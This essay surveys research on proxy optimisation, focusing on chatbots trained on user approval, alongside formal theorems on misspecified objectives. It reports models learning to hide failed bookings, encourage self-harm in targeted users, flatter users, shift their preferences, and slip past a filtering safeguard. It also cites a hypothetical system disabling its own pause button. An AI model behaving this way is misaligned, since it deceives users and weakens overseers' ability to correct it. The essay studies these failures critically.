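A chatbot can win approval by answering well, but also by hiding a mistake, flattering the user or changing what the user wants. Wang and colleagues class sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) as a form of reward hacking. A sedative can quieten a nursing-home resident without improving her care, and a chatbot's words might similarly raise its ratings without helping the user.

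Facebook looked for a better target than clicks several years before chatbots became popular. Research suggested that people felt better after talking with friends online than after scrolling past their posts, so around the end of 2017 the company began to promote "meaningful interactions." *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, published by the Partnership on AI, which Facebook helps to fund, reconstructs how this worked. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content they found meaningful, built a model to predict meaningful interactions, and ranked posts partly by those predictions. By Facebook's estimate, a related change to its videos cut time on the site by about 5 per cent. The company published no evaluation of whether users' well-being improved.

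### Training on simulated users

Training a chatbot on real people's approval to find out whether it harms them would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore had language models play the users and rate the chatbot's answers. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training.

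Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation. It makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer users liked and less likely to give the kinds they disliked. The researchers then had the updated model talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising. The table shows the four settings they used.

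| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took it |
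| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from Google, with up to 27 billion adjustable numbers, developed it too.

At first, all the simulated users were "gameable," meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth, so the researchers reduced the share of gameable users in that setting. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background details and encouraged them to harm themselves or others, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

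A made-up example shows how this targeting raises approval. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are gameable. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 90 per cent of ordinary users and 10 per cent of gameable ones, and these percentages are reversed for harmful advice. Giving everyone honest advice gets 884 thumbs-up, and giving everyone harmful advice gets 116. Giving harmful advice to the 20 gameable users and honest advice to the rest gets 900. A manager who looked only at the total would see approval rise from 88.4 to 90 per cent, and might think the chatbot had improved modestly.

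Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model became subtler. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy setting, GPT-4o-mini could recognise harmful answers, but some borderline conversations got through, and the model still learned from them to give harmful answers.

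Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after the harmful training, and did not change at all when 2 per cent of the therapy users were gameable. Adding the safe examples improved the scores without stopping the harm, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

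These experiments show that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers may be enough to train a chatbot to produce them, and that a developer who checks average behaviour could miss the problem. They can't show how many real people reward such answers, because the researchers set that proportion in advance.

### When the system can change what people want

In the risky-choice setting, the model got better ratings by first persuading the user to do something. A system that can also change people's preferences has another way to raise its score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that most training methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, can change from step to step, partly because of what the system does. If a is the system's action at each step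 and R is the person's rating of it, then

total score = R(a₁, judged by θ₁) + R(a₂, judged by θ₂) + …

In one example, a user called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he rates this −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing +100. Suppose showing him none scores zero. The running total for showing them is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, although its objective doesn't refer to conspiracy theories or persuasion.

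Whether this counts as a success depends on which Bob does the rating. The table applies the same numbers to ten steps.

| Who rates the ten steps | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and, once changed, cannot return to the first. If the average rating per step is higher after the change than the best average possible without it, then changing the person gives the system a higher total rating whenever it plans far enough ahead.

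Making systems plan only a step or two ahead would protect Bob, but a recommendation system that plans only one step ahead favours clickbait, which people click on now and regret later. When YouTube penalised clickbait, engagement fell in the short term but recovered within a few months, according to the Partnership on AI. Planning further ahead helps when people come to dislike what the system did to them, but makes things worse when they come to like it, as Bob did.

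Some influence is welcome, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish it from unwelcome influence. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, the scores could be the same. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could lead to unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In the conspiracy theory example, the system would leave Bob alone, but the same objective would also rule out the piano lessons.

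### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described what had changed in the training and why testing had not stopped the release.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

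OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

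The user trial was a poor check on this problem because it measured approval, which the training had just been raising. An update could have passed by pleasing people without serving them better.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days could have affected many people.

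OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The ratings are a plausible cause, but the company's account doesn't prove they were the main one. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

### Advice that people prefer

Other chatbots are sycophantic too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. On general questions about personal problems, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where voters had said yes. The models said the person was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

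Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about an invented conflict and a chatbot's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a less agreeable one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

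A company that trained on those ratings would reward advice that made people less willing to make up with each other. However, the experiments measured people's intentions straight afterwards, so we don't know whether they later apologised. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the less agreeable answer also matched the Reddit voters' judgement, so some of the difference there may come from people accepting criticism rather than from flattery.

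A newer study by an overlapping team deals with both problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. Their main experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and felt better after each conversation. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral chatbot.

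That difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though a preregistered one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and family seemed less satisfying because the chatbot was almost as good at making people feel understood. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one.

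*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of companion chatbots at two points in time and found that sustained use predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study was observational, so users may have turned to chatbots because they were already withdrawing from others.

### How users rate conversations they may regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. They define a chatbot as disempowering someone to the extent that it leads her to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not her own, or act against her values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might agree that strangers are spying on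 the user, declare that her partner is a narcissist, or write every message she sends him.

A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

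The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. When users showed signs of having acted against their own values, their ratings were well below average. Some had sent a message that the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." But when users had come to believe something false, ratings were above average, presumably because most had not realised it was false.

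Only some users rate their conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could also reflect people's lasting desire to let others decide for them.

The researchers then tested whether a preference model would push a chatbot in the same direction. Claude produced 32 answers to each of 360 prompts they had designed to invite disempowering responses. A preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness then picked the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed how likely the selected one was to be disempowering. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means the preference model offered little protection.

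### Paternalism

If most people choose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives, a developer who gives them a different one appears to be deciding what is good for them. Users, unlike sedated nursing-home residents, can close the program. The Partnership on AI warns of "technocratic and paternalistic traps" when companies choose well-being measures on users' behalf. Sharma and colleagues share part of this worry. They argue that a chatbot disempowers a person even if it replaces her values with better ones.

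The objection has some force against a developer who refuses to let an adult have a flattering chatbot. OpenAI responded to it partly by promising users more control, including a choice of personalities. But the objection doesn't justify training on every thumbs-up. In the simulated booking, the user approves because he thinks he has a ticket. He wanted to travel, so telling him the booking failed respects his wishes more than misleading him for a good rating does.

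What respect requires is less clear when someone's wishes change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. After a few weeks she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. The assistant must override either her current wish or her earlier one. If it has spent those weeks soothing her worries about her health, her new request is also weaker evidence of what she would have chosen without that influence.

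### Asking people later

Companies could wait before asking users for a rating. By then the traveller would know he had no ticket, and someone who had sent a chatbot's message would know how her friend had reacted. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Sharma and colleagues' ratings give some support to this approach, because approval was lower when users had seen the consequences and regretted them.

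Delaying the rating doesn't help if the user never discovers the problem. The people who had adopted false beliefs mostly still held them, and Bob's rating at the end is the highest of all. Delayed ratings may also miss people who have stopped using the chatbot. They leave out the friend who never got an apology, because the friend doesn't rate the chatbot.

Developers can reduce these problems by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and asking them about their lives rather than about the chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. The Partnership on AI favours questions such as how satisfied people are with their life as a whole, because passing moods have little effect on the answers. It also warns that optimising for survey responses alone would probably fail. A chatbot trained to raise reported life satisfaction might do so by persuading people to expect less.

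## What the cases share and where they differ

A chatbot user and a resident of a dementia ward can both end up worse off when somebody maximises how content they seem, even though the user can close the program and the resident can't leave the building. The table compares these two cases with the other five.

| Case | Metric | Optimiser | Route taken | What was lost | Could people leave or refuse? | How the failure came to light |
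|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cities | Headcount | Players and learning programs | Cramming in housing, omitting services | Health, schooling, clean air | Only by fixed rules, which players learned to satisfy | Other figures in the game |
| Economic history | People per unit of land | Nobody | Better farming fed more people | Gains in income per head | Varied | Separate income estimates |
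| State population targets | Births in Romania, sterilisations in India | Governments and their officials | Bans, quotas, threats | Lives, abandoned children, trust in clinics | At a high price | Death records, orphanages, an inquiry |
| Nursing homes | Quiet residents, then the antipsychotic rate | Staff and managers | Sedation, false diagnoses | Alertness, proper care, some lives | Mostly not | Inspections, insurance claims |
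| Policing | Recorded crime, street stops | Commanders | Omitting or downgrading crimes, stopping more people | Help for victims, liberty | No | Audits, victim surveys, a lawsuit |
| Simulated public policy | Average speed and similar rewards | Learning programs | Holding cars on a ramp | Journey time | No | Researchers computed the true reward |
| Chatbots | User approval | Training programs | Flattery, hidden failures | Sound advice, goodwill towards others | Yes | Experiments, testers, user complaints |

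Economic history differs from the other six cases because historians only read density as a sign of prosperity and could not raise it. In the other six, someone optimised the measure, and each time the failure showed up in a second record that the optimiser didn't control or had no reason to alter. OpenAI noticed its sycophantic update within days, while the full harm of Romania's abortion ban became public only after 23 years. The delay seems to have depended less on the size of the damage than on who was free to publish it.

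Whether people can leave explains much of the difference between the cases, but the chatbots are an exception. Many users prefer the flattering version, and being free to leave protects people only from losses they notice.

Most of the mathematics on proxies concerns real extremes, such as sedated residents and stationary cars, and not false records.

### Measures that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, all of which people want more of. Because resources are limited, a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. Welfare depends on all L attributes, but the optimiser's proxy depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The optimiser changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high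 as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if health, for example, were missing from the proxy and still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce health slightly and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

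A hypothetical town illustrates the size of the effect. Its welfare is the sum of its scores for headcount, order, health and freedom. No score can be negative, and the squares of the four scores can sum to at most 100. The town starts with 5 of each, which reaches the limit, since 4 × 25 = 100. Its governor then maximises headcount plus order, raising both equally.

| Headcount and order (each) | Health and freedom (each) | Proxy | Welfare |
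|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 and welfare falls from 20 to 14.1. Most of the welfare loss comes late in the proxy's rise. Welfare falls by about half a point over the first 2 points of proxy gain, and by nearly 2 points over the last 0.14. A governor who stopped at 12 would have had almost half of the possible proxy gain with little loss of welfare.

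The policy's effect also depends on where the town starts. A town with headcount and order each at 1 and health and freedom each at 7 has a welfare of 16. The same policy would first raise this to 20, then lower it to 14.1, so anyone who checked halfway would conclude that it was working.

This example counts order as part of welfare, which favours the governor. If obedience is worth nothing in itself, welfare is the sum of the other three and falls from 15 to 7.1. Neth points out that the first theorem still applies in such cases, because it only requires the proxy to rise with the attributes the proxy counts.

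In this model, residents' ability to leave is another limit on what the governor can do. If they leave as soon as health or freedom drops below 4, he can raise headcount and order to at most 5.83 each, and welfare falls only to 19.7. If he locks the gates, he removes that limit, and welfare can fall to 14.1.

The model doesn't cover false records, because the proxy always measures its own attributes correctly. It also assumes that neglecting an attribute frees something the optimiser can use. Leaving out hospitals did this in Magnasanti, but it isn't clear that leaving out health ordinances did.

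### When the loss has no limit

In the four-attribute town, the loss stops at about 6 points because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first, compactness, is that for any level of welfare, however low, continually changing the world in one direction must eventually lead to a state that either needs more resources than are available or is worse than that level. This condition ignores the floors on attributes. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, maximising any proxy that omits an attribute brings welfare to or below the chosen level. Without compactness, at least one such proxy avoids this result.

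The sum of squares can't illustrate this, because below zero a further drop in health would use up resources instead of freeing them. A formula from Neth works better. Suppose welfare is order plus health, the proxy is order alone, and the limit on resources is

2^order + 2^health ≤ 20

If health can't go below 0, order and welfare both reach 4.25. If the floor is −10, order reaches 4.32 and welfare falls to −5.7. If the floor is −100, order is still about 4.32, but welfare falls to −95.7. The optimiser trades 100 points of health for less than 0.1 points of order because the proxy gives health no weight.

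A ruler who maximises headcount has to keep most people alive, so their health can't fall below some minimum. Maximising compliance sets no such minimum, because unconscious or dead people break no rules.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Even when it holds, welfare may not fall unless some floor is low. If health can't go below 0 in the last example, welfare falls from 6 to 4.25 in a town that starts with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 in one that starts with 2 of each. Compactness also excludes every measure of welfare that has a lowest possible value, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

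Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to check against a real case. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The first theorem then implies that maximising the proxy ends worse than doing nothing. The four-attribute town with 5 of each meets this condition, because with health at zero the best it could do is 5.8 of each of the others, a welfare of 17.3 instead of 20. Minimal Balance, a weaker condition, holds if the best possible state keeps at least one missing attribute above its floor. It shows only that maximising the proxy misses the best state, and the result may still be better than today.

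This analysis covers where optimisation ends up but not how quickly it gets there, so a proxy that must eventually fail could serve well for years.

### Treating the means as the goal

People often value compliance as a means to something else, as when a patient follows unpleasant instructions to recover. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that a reward function that gives even a little credit for the means can lead to very bad outcomes.

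The example has three states, which could describe a clinic with one bed. A day with the bed empty scores 0, and a patient arrives with probability ε each day. A day on which the patient follows orders scores −1. If the clinic then completes the treatment, the patient recovers the next day, which scores M, and the bed is empty again. But the clinic can instead keep the patient following orders for as long as it likes.

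Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The bed stays empty for 100 days on average, so a full round takes about 102 days and earns 100 − 1 = 99. Now suppose the clinic's proxy is correct except that it gives 5 for each day of compliance instead of −1.

| Policy | Proxy score per day | True score per day |
|---|---|---|
| Treat, discharge and wait | 105 / 102 = 1.03 | 99 / 102 = 0.97 |
| Keep the patient complying | 5 | −1 |

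A clinic that maximises the proxy never discharges anyone, which produces an average of −1 a day, the worst of any policy in the example. The example uses a credit of 5, but any credit above about 0.99 a day, less than a hundredth of the value of a recovery, is enough to cause this.

The situation is this sensitive because the valuable outcome can't happen often, and a step towards it is easy to repeat although unpleasant in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a reward function mixes a state's true reward with the value of what that state leads to, even a small fixed share of the second produces the worst policy once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

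Designers treat a means as an end when they deliberately reward intermediate steps, as in CoastRunners. A system can also learn this mistake from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy, whereas a common training method assumes that people choose whatever is rewarding at the time. In one earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a program trained on human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

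The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mistake to be too strict for real systems. A real clinic would also lose patients who weren't getting better, because they could walk out, unlike patients on a locked ward.

### When selecting on a measure backfires

How strictly one can select on a proxy depends on how often the proxy is very wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses the case where the proxy equals the goal plus an error unrelated to the goal. The table shows what happens among the highest scores.

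| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting more strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Normal distribution | Still useful, but less and less so |
| Spread evenly between two limits | Exponential distribution, with more large errors than the normal | Eventually useless, though harmless |
| Extremes rarer than those of the error | Power law, with huge errors fairly common | Eventually harmful |

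How strictly a planner can select on a measure depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 and the errors are normal, the paper's formula implies that the measure remains a fair guide down to roughly the best one in 50 billion. With power-law errors and the same correlation, it can be counterproductive to pick more strictly than the top 14 per cent. If the correlation falls to 0.9, that threshold becomes about 49 per cent, so a planner should do little more than discard the worse half. Picking the top 1 per cent safely under power-law errors would require a correlation of 0.99995.

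As long as the error is unrelated to the goal, selecting for high scores can't do worse on average than choosing at random. It is "harmful" only in that the planner loses the gains that milder selection would have brought.

That protection disappears when the error depends on the goal. If huge errors are most common where the goal is worst, strict selection can make the expected result infinitely bad, even when the errors average zero at every level of the goal. Compliance plausibly fits this pattern. Sedated patients and frightened citizens look far more content than they are, while patients in a well-run ward look about as content as they are. Selecting the quietest ward may therefore select one of the worst. Density has the same problem if some towns can stop their residents from leaving.

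A planner will seldom know which row of the table applies, because extreme errors are rare and few of them appear in past data.

### Capable optimisers and catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must specify about human preferences before a very capable AI system could safely maximise a fixed objective. They consider objectives that score only the outcome, not how the system achieved it.

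They call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is the result of acting without any information about the world or what people want. For example, a robot that moves its joints at random will fall over, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the result of a highly capable system pursuing a goal unrelated to anything people want. They expect this to be much worse, because the system would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

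They then prove that an objective that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1 / p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of pursuing an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is impossibly large. Describing one safe outcome in full might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of such descriptions in case the first ones turned out to be unattainable.

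The conclusion depends heavily on those guesses. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, the unrelated goal yields about 0.01 (including an allowance for variation), and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 million bits, about the file size of a small photograph.

The proof also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its surroundings, and that knowing how people feel about one outcome gives no clue to how they feel about any other. The second assumption is plainly false of welfare, because anyone who knows that people want to avoid one famine can infer that they want to avoid others. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes that people value equally, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic cases to later work. So far, they have explained clearly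 how a competent system could cause a catastrophe, but have not given good evidence of how likely that is.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. For any limit on how much information an objective can contain, some objective within that limit does better than acting blindly if it is optimised with the right amount of pressure. The law proves that this amount exists but doesn't show how to find it.

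### Why many proxies do no great harm

Most documented gaming is mild, as Marklund and colleagues say in the 2026 paper. They add that designers can typically fix a faulty objective once they see the problem. The burning boat in CoastRunners hurt nobody. Four of the nine deliberately faulty rewards in the traffic, epidemic, diabetes and Riverraid tests did no damage to the true reward. Even in American nursing homes, most of the national fall in antipsychotic use seems to have been real.

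The four-attribute model helps to explain this. A poor town with 3 of everything uses only 36 of its 100 units of resources and has a welfare of 12. If its governor maximises headcount plus order, welfare still rises to 14.1. Proxies work well when there are unused resources to draw on, and many institutions have plenty. Optimisers also rarely have enough control to push every other attribute to its minimum.

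Measuring the real objective also takes resources, and Neth suggests comparing their value with the welfare lost by using the proxy. Maximising the proxy leaves the town 5.9 points short of the best possible state. If finding out what residents need would take resources worth more than that, the governor should keep the crude measure.

The seven cases don't show how often proxies fail, because researchers and journalists tend to write about the ones that went wrong rather than the many that didn't. The machine-learning examples were mild partly because they took place in games and simulators.

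In these cases, the damage depended more on the optimiser's power over people than on its ingenuity. The governments of Romania and India did serious harm without having to search very cleverly, while Vincent Ocasla searched for years and harmed only simulated people. This is compatible with the 2026 theorem, in which a capable system is one that can bring about the outcomes it aims for. A police force can add to that ability just as intelligence can.

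### Revising the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can avoid this failure by changing the proxy as conditions change. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the welfare gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to produce it. When the town has 1 each of headcount and order and 7 each of health and freedom, the sensitivities are 0.5 for the first pair and 0.07 for the second, so headcount plus order is a good target for now. Once all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and optimisation should stop.

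Welfare keeps rising if the designer always targets the most sensitive attributes and checks often enough, provided the optimiser moves slowly compared with the checks and wastes nothing. A wasteful optimiser might destroy a great deal of health for a trivial gain in order, and only switching it off at once is guaranteed to prevent this.

Neth's objection is hard to answer. Anyone who can calculate sensitivities can already measure welfare, and people use proxies because they can't measure it. A less demanding rule is to pursue the best available proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only judging whether things are improving or worsening, though harm can be slow to appear and may have causes other than the proxy.

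A further practical difficulty in these cases is that someone has to be willing and able to stop. American regulators took about ten years to replace a measure they knew some homes were falsifying, and in Romania the ruler who set the target also controlled the press.

### Limiting the search

Another remedy is to keep the proxy but optimise it less. Maier and colleagues argue that AI developers need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will break. They also argue that severe failure is plausibly the default, since the gap between what developers intend and what they train is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. The first argument is stronger. Not knowing how a proxy's errors are distributed is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst distribution the most likely. It also makes it hard to decide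 where the limit should be.

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an optimiser with a built-in limit, the quantiliser. It ranks a range of ordinary behaviour by the proxy and picks at random from the top share, such as the best tenth. Suppose officials are equally likely to adopt any of 1,000 plans to raise a town's headcount, one of which is to lock the gates. If locking the gates scores highest, a maximiser will choose it, while a quantiliser picks from the best 100 plans and so chooses it one time in 100. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among ordinary officials, so however wrong the proxy is, the expected harm is at most ten times what those officials would cause.

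Repetition weakens this protection. A governor who draws a new plan every month for ten years has about a 70 per cent chance of locking the gates at some point. The protection also depends on ordinary behaviour being decent. If a tenth of nursing homes already sedate residents for convenience and those homes are the quietest, a quantiliser that picks from the quietest tenth will always sedate. The penalty on unfamiliar situations in the traffic simulator had the same weakness.

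Governments could apply a cruder limit by giving officials no credit for results beyond the target. India did the opposite in 1976, when officials gained by exceeding their targets.

### Targeting people's options

A planner could instead aim directly at people's ability to leave or refuse. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose something similar as an objective for AI systems. The system doesn't guess what a person wants. It considers a wide range of goals she might have, estimates the probability V that she could achieve each one if she tried, and calculates her power as

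power = log₂(sum of V² over all goals)

A woman who can be sure of staying in a town or leaving it, whichever she chooses, has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If the border guards stop half of those who try to leave, her power falls to log₂(1 + 0.25), or about 0.32 bits. If the gates are locked, it falls to zero. The estimates of power allow for people's limited knowledge and reasoning, so offering her hundreds of confusing choices won't raise it.

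Such a measure would have registered the harm of Romania's decree on the day it took effect, years before most of the deaths. It would also penalise sedation, even if the ward looked peaceful.

The experimental evidence is limited. In a small grid world, a simulated human stood behind a locked door and a robot was trained to increase her power without being given her goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham also list behaviour that people might not welcome. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more, and it might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was very helpful.

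To protect the weakest, the formula combines people's scores so that no gain to one other person can outweigh the loss of someone's last choice between two options. This protection fails in larger groups. Suppose three people have two guaranteed options each. Under the formula, leaving one of them with a single option is an improvement if the other two get eight each. A government could therefore still use the formula to justify locking up a few people for the benefit of many.

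Heitzig and Potham recommend maximising their measure only "softly," with some randomness, because the measure may leave out aspects of power that matter. An incomplete list of goals could cause such an omission. An Indian labourer in 1976 could refuse sterilisation and lose his ration card, or accept it and eat. If the list contains "refuse" and "eat" as separate goals, he appears to have a choice between them. The coercion is visible only if the list also includes the combined goal "refuse and eat."
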